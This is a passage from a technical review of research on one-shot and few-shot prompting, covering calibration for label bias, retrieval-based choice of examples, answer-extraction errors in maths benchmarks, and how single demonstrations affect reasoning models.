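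Contextual calibration can also lower accuracy on tasks with two input texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models on 13 tasks. Their main "one-shot" prompts had one demonstration per label, so at least two in total. For the smaller model, contextual calibration lowered average accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4%. On QNLI, which pairs a question with a sentence, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when the question and the sentence are both "N/A", the match biases the model towards "entailment". The correction would then remove a preference that exists only for the empty input. For the larger model, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%, and QNLI accuracy also rose.

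Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the bias from real test questions. They average each label's score over a batch of questions and subtract that average from the label's score on each question. This raised average accuracy to 74.4% for the smaller model and 81.1% for the larger one. However, the method can treat a true imbalance as bias. If 80% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, a high average score for "positive" is partly justified.

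A separate test on RTE used a single random demonstration. After correction for label bias, accuracy was mostly the same whichever demonstration was used. This suggests that label bias caused much of the difference between single examples on that task.

The largest test of contextual calibration was also unfavourable. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) tested the method on 279 tasks with ten models, using prompts with 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 demonstrations. Calibration brought little or no gain in accuracy and made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. Researchers still use the method as a standard comparison, for instance in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026).

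Both the label and the text of a demonstration can bias the model's answers. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J four sets of news articles in which all four labels were equally common. When the articles were mostly related to sport, the average probability of "sports" was 30%, compared with 25% for each of the other three sets. Their correction removes each demonstration in turn and measures how the model labels it, given the others. With only one demonstration, there are no others, so this method cannot measure the bias that the demonstration itself causes.

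### One example of each label in turn

Newer models are still vulnerable to one-sided labels. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations. When all eight carried the same misleading label, accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight carried the misleading label and 0% when all eight did. A one-shot prompt is always one-sided because it has only one label, although one demonstration probably has a much weaker effect than eight.

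Dikaios and colleagues tried ten single demonstrations of each label and compared the labels. The MNLI labels are "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" and "neutral". QNLI and SciTail each have one label for entailment and one for its absence.

Demonstrations labeled entailment gave the best one-shot results in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Phi-4-mini on MNLI and Mistral 7B on all three datasets. For Mistral, none of the differences between labels was statistically significant, but with ten demonstrations per label, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

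Dikaios and colleagues report 23 p-values for differences between labels, and 13 are below .05. If the label never mattered, we would expect only about one, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Individual results are less certain. The MNLI values appear to be adjusted for the three comparisons within each model, but not for the number of models and datasets. Gemma 2's result on SciTail (p = .047) would not be significant under a stricter adjustment. Even the lowest values, .005, are above the threshold of about .002 that the simplest adjustment for 23 tests requires. With ten pairs and the approximation that Dikaios and colleagues seem to have used, .005 is the lowest possible value, and it means that all ten differences went the same way.

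To find out whether the demonstrations unbalanced the answers, Dikaios and colleagues calculated the total variation distance between the model's mix of answers and the true mix of labels. If q(y) is the share of answers that are label y, and p(y) is its true share, the distance is

½ × Σ |q(y) − p(y)|,

where the sum runs over all the labels. It is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two mixes to match. For example, the three MNLI labels are equally common. If a model answers "entailment" 50% of the time, "contradiction" 30% and "neutral" 20%, the distance is about 0.17. If it always gives the same answer, the distance is 0.67. A distance of zero does not mean that the answers are right, since a model could give each label the correct number of times but to the wrong questions.

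| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Entailment example | Contradiction example | Neutral example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MNLI | 0.260 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.607 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MNLI | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SciTail | 0.117 | 0.072 | – | 0.089 |
| Phi-4-mini, SciTail | 0.361 | 0.183 | – | 0.313 |

On MNLI, the answers of both Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 were closer to the true mix of labels with no demonstration than with any of the three kinds. With neutral demonstrations, Llama 3.2's distance from the true mix was 0.607, which is possible only if a single label made up about 94% of its answers, though the distance does not show which label. Each figure pools the answers from ten demonstrations, so shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel out, and a typical single demonstration could unbalance the answers more than the table suggests.

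On SciTail, by contrast, both kinds of demonstration brought the answers closer to the true mix. For Llama 3.1 8B, an entailment demonstration reduced the distance between the model's mix of answers and the true mix by about 0.1 on both MNLI and QNLI, and its F1 scores rose as well. But a better mix cannot explain every improvement, because entailment demonstrations on MNLI raised Llama 3.2's F1 score even though its mix became slightly worse.

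Dikaios and colleagues suggest that entailment examples may give the model more useful information for telling the labels apart. Alternatively, some of the models may have answered "entailment" too rarely in the zero-shot setting, and the example offset this. Correcting the label probabilities could help separate these explanations. If the advantage of entailment examples then disappeared, it probably came from label bias. The experimenters had the probabilities but did not try this correction. Given what happened on QNLI, the average over real questions would be a better basis for it than "N/A".

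The wording of the QNLI labels may also affect the scores. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models can favour some labels because of their length, and Dikaios and colleagues did not adjust the score of "Not Entailment" for its extra tokens. Their prompt also requires exactly one word, but "Not Entailment" is two. A demonstration with that label shows that two words are acceptable, so it could change the scores for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the texts.

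On MNLI, Phi-4-mini's answers collapsed to a single label when the prompt contained one demonstration. If the collapse was complete, its accuracy was about 33% and its macro-F1 about 0.17, compared with 0.51 in the zero-shot setting. The collapse persisted with up to five demonstrations, even when the prompt included one example of each label, so showing only one label cannot be the whole cause. With 15 demonstrations, the model's F1 score reached 0.81. On QNLI, it did not collapse with few examples.

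### One example per label can also unbalance the answers

An obvious remedy is to show one example of each label. Sercan Karakaş and Yusuf Şimşek used such a prompt in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* and called it "one-shot". They asked three instruction-tuned models to identify Turkish light verb constructions, in which a noun carries most of the meaning and the verb adds little. "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration" is a rough English equivalent, while "Ali gave Ayşe a pen" uses the verb literally. For each verb, the prompt included one sentence with a light verb construction and one without.

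The test had 147 sentences, of which 49 contained a light verb construction, so the correct share of "yes" answers is 33%. The share of "yes" answers in the table is calculated from the published error counts.

| Model | Prompt | "Yes" answers | Constructions found | False alarms (of 98) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zero-shot | 2% | 0 of 49 | 3 | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One per label | 71% | 43 of 49 | 61 | 54.4% |
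| Qwen 2.5 14B | Zero-shot | 12% | 6 of 49 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | One per label | 18% | 24 of 49 | 2 | 81.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Zero-shot | 4% | 3 of 49 | 3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | One per label | 40% | 41 of 49 | 18 | 82.3% |

Without demonstrations, all three models nearly always answered "no", and always doing so would give an accuracy of 66.7%. Adding demonstrations with the same pair of labels left Llama and Qwen with opposite biases. Llama went from almost never answering "yes" to answering it far too often, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. Qwen still answered "yes" too rarely, but it distinguished the two kinds of sentence much better. It found four times as many constructions with fewer false alarms, which a uniform shift towards "yes" could not achieve.

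Recency bias cannot explain the difference between the models, because the negative example came last in the published prompt, which should have pushed both towards "no". The comparison with zero-shot is less controlled, because the Turkish zero-shot prompt put the test sentence before the label definitions and the prompt with examples put it after them. Adding pairs for several other verbs helped only partly. Llama's false alarms fell from 61 to 43, and Qwen found 35 of the 49 constructions.

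## Choosing a different example for each question

A fixed example can correct the answer to one question and spoil the answer to another, so choosing a separate example for each test question might improve accuracy. The possible gain depends on how often the choice of example determines whether an answer is right.

In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on program code, on eight reasoning datasets. They used handwritten demonstrations from an earlier study, which had seven or eight for most datasets and four for AQuA, a set of algebra questions. They tested the demonstrations with and without a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the answer.

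Using one random demonstration instead of the full set lowered accuracy by 0 to 7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that a single demonstration brings most of the benefit of prompting with examples. But they report no zero-shot scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the examples helped, or by how much.

They then tried every demonstration on every question. They call a demonstration positive for a question if the model answers correctly with it, and negative if the model answers wrongly. If N is the number of demonstrations and pₙ the share of questions with exactly n positive ones, the expected accuracy with one random demonstration is

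p₁ × 1/N + p₂ × 2/N + … + p_N × N/N.

A question with six positive demonstrations out of eight, for example, counts as three-quarters of a correct answer. The sum is 52% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 71% on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions. Chen and colleagues note that these figures match the measured accuracy, as expected, because the sum is equivalent to the average accuracy of the N demonstrations.

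The model answered about 83% of GSM8K questions correctly when each question that had a positive demonstration was paired with one, compared with about 60% when the prompt contained all eight demonstrations. Chen and colleagues infer that one well-chosen demonstration is much better than eight, and that the model is poor at recognising which of the eight to follow.

### Why 83% is a best-of-eight score

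Nobody can tell whether a demonstration is positive until someone has checked the model's answer. The 83% is therefore the share of questions that the model got right at least once in eight attempts, each with a different demonstration. This score can be high even if the demonstrations are useless. For example, one of the eight datasets asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. A model that guessed yes or no at random would be right at least once in eight attempts on 99.6% of these questions.

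The GSM8K results would look the same if the choice of demonstration made no difference. Suppose each question has a fixed chance of a correct answer, whichever demonstration is in the prompt. Suppose also that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.55 and 0.51, which puts many questions close to 0% or 100%. The average accuracy is then 52%, and the model answers 83% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. It answers 40% of them correctly at least six times and 28% at most once. Chen and colleagues report almost exactly these shares, 40.0% and 28.3%, for what they call easy and hard questions. The published figures therefore can't rule out that the choice was irrelevant, though they don't prove it.

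A second run would help to separate the two explanations. The experimenter would keep the positive demonstration found for each question and change something trivial, such as the wording of the instruction. Accuracy should stay near 83% if the demonstration helped, and fall back to about 52% if the result was luck. As another control, the experimenter could attempt each question eight times with the same demonstration and a trivial rewording each time, then count the questions with at least one correct answer. Different demonstrations would have to beat that score, not the score from a single attempt.

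The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Chen and colleagues found that adding more positive demonstrations to a single positive one lowered accuracy on easy questions, while adding more negative demonstrations to a single negative one raised accuracy on hard questions. They attribute both results to interference between demonstrations. But they had chosen each starting demonstration because it led to a right or wrong answer, so almost any change to the prompt would move accuracy back towards the average. In the beta distribution example, a fresh prompt would lower accuracy on the easy questions from 100% to about 87% and raise it on the hard ones from 0% to about 10%.

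The 83% is still useful as a ceiling, because no rule for choosing among those eight demonstrations could have scored higher on the same set of answers. A usable rule has to choose without seeing the correct answer, and may score far lower.

### Retrieving the most similar example

The most common rule is to pick the labelled examples that most resemble the test question. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, did this in four steps:

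1. Use a sentence encoder, a smaller language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, to convert the input of every example in the candidate pool.
2. Convert the test question in the same way.
3. Calculate the distance between the question and each example, and keep the k nearest.
4. Put these examples and their answers in the prompt, followed by the test question.

For the review "The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again", the nearest example might be "Slow in places, but I'd see it twice". The rule never uses the test question's answer, so its accuracy fairly measures what a user could achieve.

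On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 answered 28.6% correctly with 64 random examples and 41.6% with the 64 nearest, using the best encoder. But on TriviaQA, with ten examples, the nearest examples did worse than random ones (57.5% against 59.2%) when the encoder had no further training on sentence comparison. Liu, Shen and colleagues used between 2 and 64 examples, so they did not measure the effect of retrieving exactly one example.

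Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.ICL*, tested a single retrieved example with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They compared random selection with two retrievers: BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, and GTR, which compares meanings with an encoder. Both retrievers beat random selection, with one example and with several. With Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, retrieved examples also did better overall than none, even though the model had already been trained on all five datasets.

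Luo and colleagues then trained a retriever to look for something close to Chen and colleagues' positive demonstrations. For each training question, they retrieved 100 candidates with GTR and used a smaller PaLM model to measure how probable each one made the correct answer. They trained the retriever to select the five best candidates and avoid the worst. This method uses the answers to training questions but not to test questions. The table shows PaLM's accuracy.

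| Dataset | One example, GTR | One example, trained retriever | Several examples, GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.8% | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 54.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% |
| GSM8K | 57.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |

With one example, the trained retriever beat GTR by 0.8 to 1.6 points, but it still did worse than GTR with several examples. Chen and colleagues found a much larger gap on GSM8K, 31 points between a random and a positive demonstration. The models and candidate pools differ, but we would expect this contrast if much of the 31-point gap came from repeated attempts.

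### When the example contains the answer

A retrieved example can help by containing the answer to the test question. On Natural Questions, the example retrieved by GTR had the same answer as the test question in 12% of cases. Luo and colleagues checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in most of them the two questions meant the same thing. The problem was negligible on GSM8K, where 1% of the answers matched.

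Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this possibility by skipping GPT-3 and copying the answer of the nearest example. With their basic encoder, copying scored 24.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 40.0% when GPT-3 saw 64 examples chosen with the same encoder. GPT-3 improved on copying, but part of the benefit of retrieval on this dataset comes from duplicate questions. A user whose pool contains no near-duplicates should expect a smaller benefit.

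In classification, a model that tends to repeat the demonstration's label will gain from retrieval if similar texts usually share a label, but texts about the same subject can have different labels. On ANLI, which has three labels, the example GTR retrieved had the correct label 34.8% of the time, barely more than the 33.3% expected by chance. For one test item, Luo and colleagues retrieved an example about the same passage but with a different statement to judge.

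At the other extreme, Liu, Shen and colleagues used an encoder trained on film review sentiment. Copying the labels of the nearest reviews was 92.5% accurate on IMDB, and GPT-3 reached 93.4% with three of those reviews in the prompt, so the encoder had already done nearly all of the classification.

### One retrieved example in translation

A retrieved example can also supply most of a translation. Agrawal and colleagues, whose worst single example had almost destroyed XGLM's translations, compared the best fixed example with one retrieved for each sentence. They used BM25 to find 100 candidates, then ranked them by how many of the test sentence's words and phrases each contained. The table shows BLEU scores. The news row averages four language directions, and the other rows are for German and English texts, with examples from the same field.

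| Test texts | Best fixed example | One retrieved example |
|---|---|---|
| News | 27.8 | 24.5 |
| Medical | 31.2 | 52.6 |
| Law | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| Computing | 28.7 | 40.5 |
| Koran | 14.7 | 13.8 |

The large gains came from repetitive texts. A medical leaflet may contain a question about how to take one drug, and the pool may contain the same question about another, so the model only has to change the name. Agrawal and colleagues measured this repetition by comparing the translation in the retrieved example with the correct translation of the test sentence. The average overlap was 32 BLEU points for medical texts and 34 for law, but only 10 for the Koran, even though the German sentences were just as similar. They suggest that the Koran translations followed a particular style. A good example therefore needs a similar output as well as a similar input.

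On news, the retrieved example did worse than the fixed one in all four translation directions. One likely reason is that the search looked for shared words without checking translation quality, whereas the fixed example had already performed well on a development set. A bad example does less harm among several good ones, and with 16 retrieved examples the average rose to 30.1, compared with 28.3 for the 16 best fixed ones.

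The size of the pool also matters. On medical texts, one example retrieved from 200,000 sentence pairs worked about as well as 16 retrieved from 100,000, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match. For some computing texts, no example in the pool shared any words with the text, and a good fixed example was a useful fallback.

These experiments had no zero-shot baseline, but two later studies provide some of the missing evidence. *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2024) tested 1 to 20 examples with nine models and found that examples mostly help models understand the task. With no example, Mixtral sometimes translated English into French instead of Wolof, an error that even an unrelated example might prevent. Similar examples improved the phrasing and, in Swahili, reduced uncontrolled repetition.

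Unrelated examples can also make such repetition worse. In *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025), translations from prompts with fixed, irrelevant translation pairs scored 21.6 points below zero-shot translations on COMET, a measure of translation quality. The result held in ten runs with different pairs. The translations were in the correct language but often far too long, and some repeated the same strings for different sentences. These problems did not occur when the model generated pairs to suit each sentence.

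Choosing similar examples doesn't always help. *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), whose prompts generally contained several examples, found that even "oracle" selection did no better than random selection from a high-quality development set. A selector may have little to gain when the pool is clean and no example nearly duplicates the test sentence.

### A mathematical condition for one example to help

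Similarity methods always add an example, even when none in the pool is suitable. In *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to work out when one demonstration should beat none. They had found that adding one demonstration made several models fail on 1.8% to 35% of the problems those models had solved without it, depending on the model and dataset.

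Their analysis concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets one piece of text affect how it processes another. It has four steps:

1. Simplify attention by removing the softmax, the function that turns its scores into weights adding up to 1. The output is then a sum of two terms, one from the test question alone and one added by the demonstration.
2. Note that the second term has the same form as a single training step on the demonstration. Mathematically, adding a demonstration resembles adding a training example.
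3. Estimate how one extra training example would change the model's loss on the test question, a measure of how far it is from the correct answer. With N examples in pre-training, the change is about −(1/N) × gᵀH⁻¹g′. Here g and g′ are the gradients of the loss on the test question and the demonstration, and the matrix H describes how the loss curves across the training data. The loss falls if gᵀH⁻¹g′ is positive, which roughly means that both examples would push the weights in the same direction.
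4. Find a lower bound for that product. If the bound is positive, the demonstration must help.

The result is the following condition, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector:

ρ × ‖g‖ > ‖h_test − z‖ × (‖W_V h‖/√d + μC).

- h and h_test are the model's internal vectors for the demonstration and the test question, and d is the number of entries in each.
- z is h after multiplication by two of the model's attention matrices, and W_V is a third such matrix.
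- ρ is the smallest eigenvalue of H divided by the largest, so it is between 0 and 1.
- μ limits how quickly the gradient can change, and C depends only on the model and the test question.

The first factor on the right is the distance between the model's representations of the demonstration and the test question. The second is smaller when the model is "stable" on the demonstration, meaning that the demonstration would change its weights little. For example, if the left side is 0.6 and the second factor is 2, any demonstration at a distance below 0.3 is guaranteed to help.

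The left side is large when the model still has much to learn about the test question. If the model already answers well, g is near zero and only an extremely close demonstration can meet the condition. This would fit a pattern where examples help on hard problems but not on easy ones.

Under the assumptions, a demonstration that meets the condition lowers the loss, but one that doesn't meet it may also help. Liu, Huang and colleagues say their theorems suggest harm when the condition fails, but that doesn't follow, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

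The theorem also relies on strong assumptions that real models, which use softmax and many layers, don't meet. The proof treats one matrix both as the result of pre-training, which is the same for every question, and as a quantity calculated from the test question. The theorem is therefore more useful as motivation for a selection rule than as a guarantee about a real model.

### The LMS3 selection rule

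Nobody can easily calculate the full condition for a large model, so the method that Liu, Huang and colleagues built from it, LMS3, uses two parts of the right side. It gives each candidate X the score

Score(X) = Sim(X) × Stab(X),

where Sim(X) = ‖h_test − z‖ and Stab(X) = ‖W_V h‖/√d. Despite their names, lower values mean greater similarity and stability. The paper says at one point to choose the highest scores, but the derivation calls for the lowest. The score also leaves out μC. If that term is much larger than Stab(X), the theorem would rank candidates almost entirely by distance.

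Unlike ordinary retrieval, LMS3 computes its vectors with the model that will answer the question, and uses each demonstration's solution as well as its problem. Two models may therefore get different examples for the same question.

LMS3 can also leave out the example. It ranks all candidates by Sim(X), and if the one with the best score is not among the closest λ percent, the model gets the question zero-shot. In one case with λ set to 1%, LMS3 rejected an example that ranked in the closest 1.19%, and the model kept its correct zero-shot answer. Because the threshold is relative, some example is always among the closest 1%, even if the whole pool is unsuitable.

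Liu, Huang and colleagues compared LMS3 with ten other ways of choosing one demonstration. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of these methods on MAWPS, which contains elementary word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

| Method | Llama 2 13B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH | Llama 3 8B: MAWPS | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.5 | 41.4 | 9.6 | 95.1 | 82.0 | 32.4 |
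| Random example | 81.6 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 95.1 | 81.3 | 33.0 |
| Best fixed example | 82.6 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 81.7 | 33.2 |
| BM25 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 9.8 | 93.2 | 80.5 | 33.4 |
| OpenAI encoder | 80.5 | 41.6 | 10.1 | 96.5 | 80.9 | 34.6 |
| LMS3 | 85.4 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 35.3 |

On the two easier datasets, the ten competing methods fell below zero-shot in 30 of 40 comparisons. On MATH, they did so in only 4 of 20, all with Llama 2. Liu, Huang and colleagues suggest that an example can mislead a model that already knows how to solve the problem. High accuracy also contributes, because when a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a change to the prompt can spoil 19 times as many answers as it can correct.

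Choosing an example by its similarity to the question did not reliably work better than choosing one at random. On GSM8K with Llama 3, four of the five similarity methods did worse than a random example, and all five did worse than no example. Two maths problems can both be about shopping but need different calculations, so an example with a similar story may not help much.

LMS3 beat zero-shot in all six columns, by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Some of these gains were not much larger than the noise. Llama 3 gained 1.7 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, while its zero-shot scores had standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.2. Unlike its competitors, LMS3 could also return to the zero-shot prompt. Without this rejection rule, it too sometimes fell below zero-shot. A fairer test of how LMS3 scores examples would give every method the same option. When Liu, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the examples chosen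 for Llama 3, it did slightly worse on MATH than with no example.

### Newer selectors mostly choose sets

Recent selection methods often try to avoid redundant examples, which is a concern only when the prompt contains more than one. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates which topics a test question requires, then favours examples that cover them, especially topics on which the model's zero-shot accuracy is low. Each further example has to add topics that the earlier ones missed.

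They used eight examples for open models. On MNLI, Llama 3.2 1B scored 42.1% with no examples. Random examples lowered its score to 37.9%, while nearest neighbours raised it to 50.6% and their method, TopicK, raised it to 52.8%. But part of TopicK's advantage comes from combining examples. On CommonsenseQA, which Chen and colleagues call CSQA, TopicK beat nearest neighbours by 3.1 points, and this lead shrank by 1.8 points when it stopped accounting for topics already covered.

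Kweon and colleagues give one-shot figures for a single science question, which asks what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The perplexity of the correct answer, "herbivore", fell from 2.87 with no example to 2.15 with one example about carnivores. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token, so if the answer was one token, its probability rose from 35% to 46%. Two further examples raised it to 73%. An example can therefore help without containing the answer, though we can't tell from one question how often this happens.

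For images, the best way to choose examples seems to depend on the task. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) trained a selector by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever an added example reduced the model's error. It did better than nearest neighbours on objective tasks, such as estimating a person's age from a photograph, but nearest neighbours remained best for subjective ones, such as rating how attractive a face is. Lee and colleagues explain that objective ratings require examples from across the scale, while one similar image is often enough for a subjective rating. A single example can't cover a range, and their selector starts from the nearest neighbour and learns what to add.

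Another approach is to write new examples for each question. *GRAD* (2025) trains a model to do this, but its results depend on how closely the questions resemble the training data. Qwen2.5 14B gained substantially on similar datasets, but on less similar datasets, smaller models did better with no examples than with examples written for each question.

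## Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model may need a demonstration to work out what the user wants, but an instruction-tuned model usually understands a plain request, so a demonstration adds less. It can still raise the score by helping the model solve questions it would otherwise get wrong (a task gain) or by getting the model to put an answer it already had into a form the grader accepts (a format gain).

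### Task gains and format gains

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions, and the answer extractor takes the last number in each response. Without a demonstration, the model ends one response with "Anna has 14 apples left after giving away 6". The right answer is 14, but the extractor records 6. If the prompt includes a demonstration whose solution ends with "The answer is 9", the model ends its own response with "The answer is 14", and the extractor records 14.

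| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model answers correctly | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| Correct answers that the extractor misses | 18 | 2 | −16 |
| Score | 62 | 77 | +15 |

The one-shot gain is 15 points, although the model solved one question fewer. If c is the share of questions answered correctly, m is the share answered correctly but missed by the extractor, and the subscripts give the number of demonstrations, then

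G = (c₁ − c₀) + (m₀ − m₁).

If the extractor never accepts a wrong answer, the first bracket is the task gain and the second is the format gain. Experimenters can separate the two by regrading saved responses by hand or with a better extractor. A format gain is still useful to someone whose software has to read the answers.

### A faulty extractor in mathematics tests

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this fault in widely used testing software. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Ministral 8B and two older models. The questions were the 1,319 school problems in GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

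On GSM8K, the scoring software recorded the last number in the response, not the boxed answer. In one case the model correctly boxed 6 and the software recorded 12. Under this scoring, prompts with demonstrations consistently beat zero-shot prompts. When Cheng and colleagues used the boxed answer instead, the zero-shot scores rose above all the others, but this comparison favours zero-shot prompting because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. They corrected the scores for every prompt in their later experiments.

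They also replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" while keeping the old extractor. Scores fell as they replaced first the questions and then the solutions, but demonstrations that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" and the number still beat zero-shot prompting. When they removed that phrase too, scores returned to the zero-shot level, as we would expect if much of the benefit came from showing the model how to end its response.

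With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the test question, and a preference for solutions with many steps. In most cases the eight demonstrations did no better than none, or did worse. Varying the number of demonstrations from two to eight made little difference for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. The few gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or about three questions, and on MATH nearly every selection scored below zero-shot. Cheng and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly align the format of the answer and do not improve reasoning in strong models. Their seven methods did not include LMS3, which had raised Llama 3 8B's scores slightly with one chosen demonstration or none.

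Demonstrations did clearly improve the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B, even with corrected scoring. All three are instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning alone does not make demonstrations redundant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weaker and older models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training. Better demonstrations also helped a little. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional ones, and with six of Qwen2.5-Max's solutions in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B beat its zero-shot score on MATH.

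### Do strong models ignore demonstrations?

Cheng and colleagues think the models they tested largely ignore demonstrations. Replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" hurt performance little in most settings, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better. They also found that Qwen2.5 7B gave the demonstrations little attention, though low attention scores don't prove that a text has no effect on the answer.

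Their own error counts suggest a weaker conclusion, that the demonstrations affected the answers without improving them on average. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 91 questions both with eight demonstrations and with none, on 92 only without them, and on 91 only with them. Adding the demonstrations therefore changed 183 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but raised the number of correct answers by only one. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

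With that many changes, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the experiment can rule out a large gain for this model on GSM8K, but not a gain of 1 point. It also doesn't measure the one-shot gain, because the main comparisons used two to eight demonstrations.

### What developers advise for reasoning models

Reasoning models already write long solutions of their own, and their developers have advised users to begin without examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and lists as a limitation that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". The paper gives no scores for this claim and does not specify the number of examples. Its main results include a three-shot score of 92.2 on the reading test DROP, but no zero-shot score for comparison. DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly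 and specifying the output format, without examples.

OpenAI's advice is less absolute. Its *Reasoning best practices* treats reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini as a separate family from its GPT models, with different prompting needs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's advice to try prompting reasoning models without examples first and add a few if needed. OpenAI's newer *Prompt engineering* guide, from the period of GPT-5.5, still notes that the two kinds of model may need different prompts.

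A help article from OpenAI recommends a similar order for its models in general, starting with zero-shot, then adding a couple of examples, then fine-tuning (further training on the task). It also shows how to convey a format without a demonstration, by putting an empty template in the prompt, such as "Company names:" followed by a description of the list that should go there. If a demonstration would help only with format, a template like this may be enough, and it contains no worked answer for the model to copy.

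### One worked solution on hard problems

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured how a single demonstration affects reasoning models. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models (7 and 32 billion parameters) that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a US high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they retrieved the most relevant problems from a collection of 114,000 that had long, high-quality solutions.

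One demonstration lowered accuracy in all five models on both tests, by roughly 6 to 16% on AIME and 1 to 5% on GPQA. With three demonstrations the losses were larger, up to 35% on AIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the size of each loss is uncertain, but a drop in all ten comparisons suggests the effect is real. The models trained on R1's solutions also lost accuracy, although the demonstrations were in the same style as those solutions.

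Wang and colleagues propose two causes. A model may copy steps from a similar-looking problem, or it may fail to see which part of the method carries over. Their main illustration of copying is unconvincing. The test problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, but Wang and colleagues regard this as a mistake carried over from the demonstration. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, and the difference must be even because the digits total 36. Unless the sums are equal, they must therefore differ by at least 22. That would make one sum 7 or less, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model may still have copied the idea, but this step does not explain a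 wrong answer.

They also tried to make the demonstration useful. Removing it after the model had written its reasoning, but before the final answer, recovered some of the loss. In a longer procedure, the model compares the example problem with the test problem, notes which methods might transfer, then solves the test problem without seeing the worked solution. This raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME score from 42.0% to 48.0%. Most of that gain may come from the extra computation, since taking the most common answer from three ordinary attempts scored 46.7%.

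*MSCoRe* (2025), a benchmark of tasks with several linked stages, also compares zero-shot prompts with prompts that contain one demonstration. The demonstration improved the results of Bloomz-3B and Qwen2.5-7B but consistently worsened those of DeepSeek-R1-14B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo is not a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. The two models that got worse had the stronger zero-shot scores, and *MSCoRe* suggests that the example led them away from a better approach of their own. Bloomz-3B's improvement differs from the Maltese results, where one demonstration made the BLOOMZ family perform worse.

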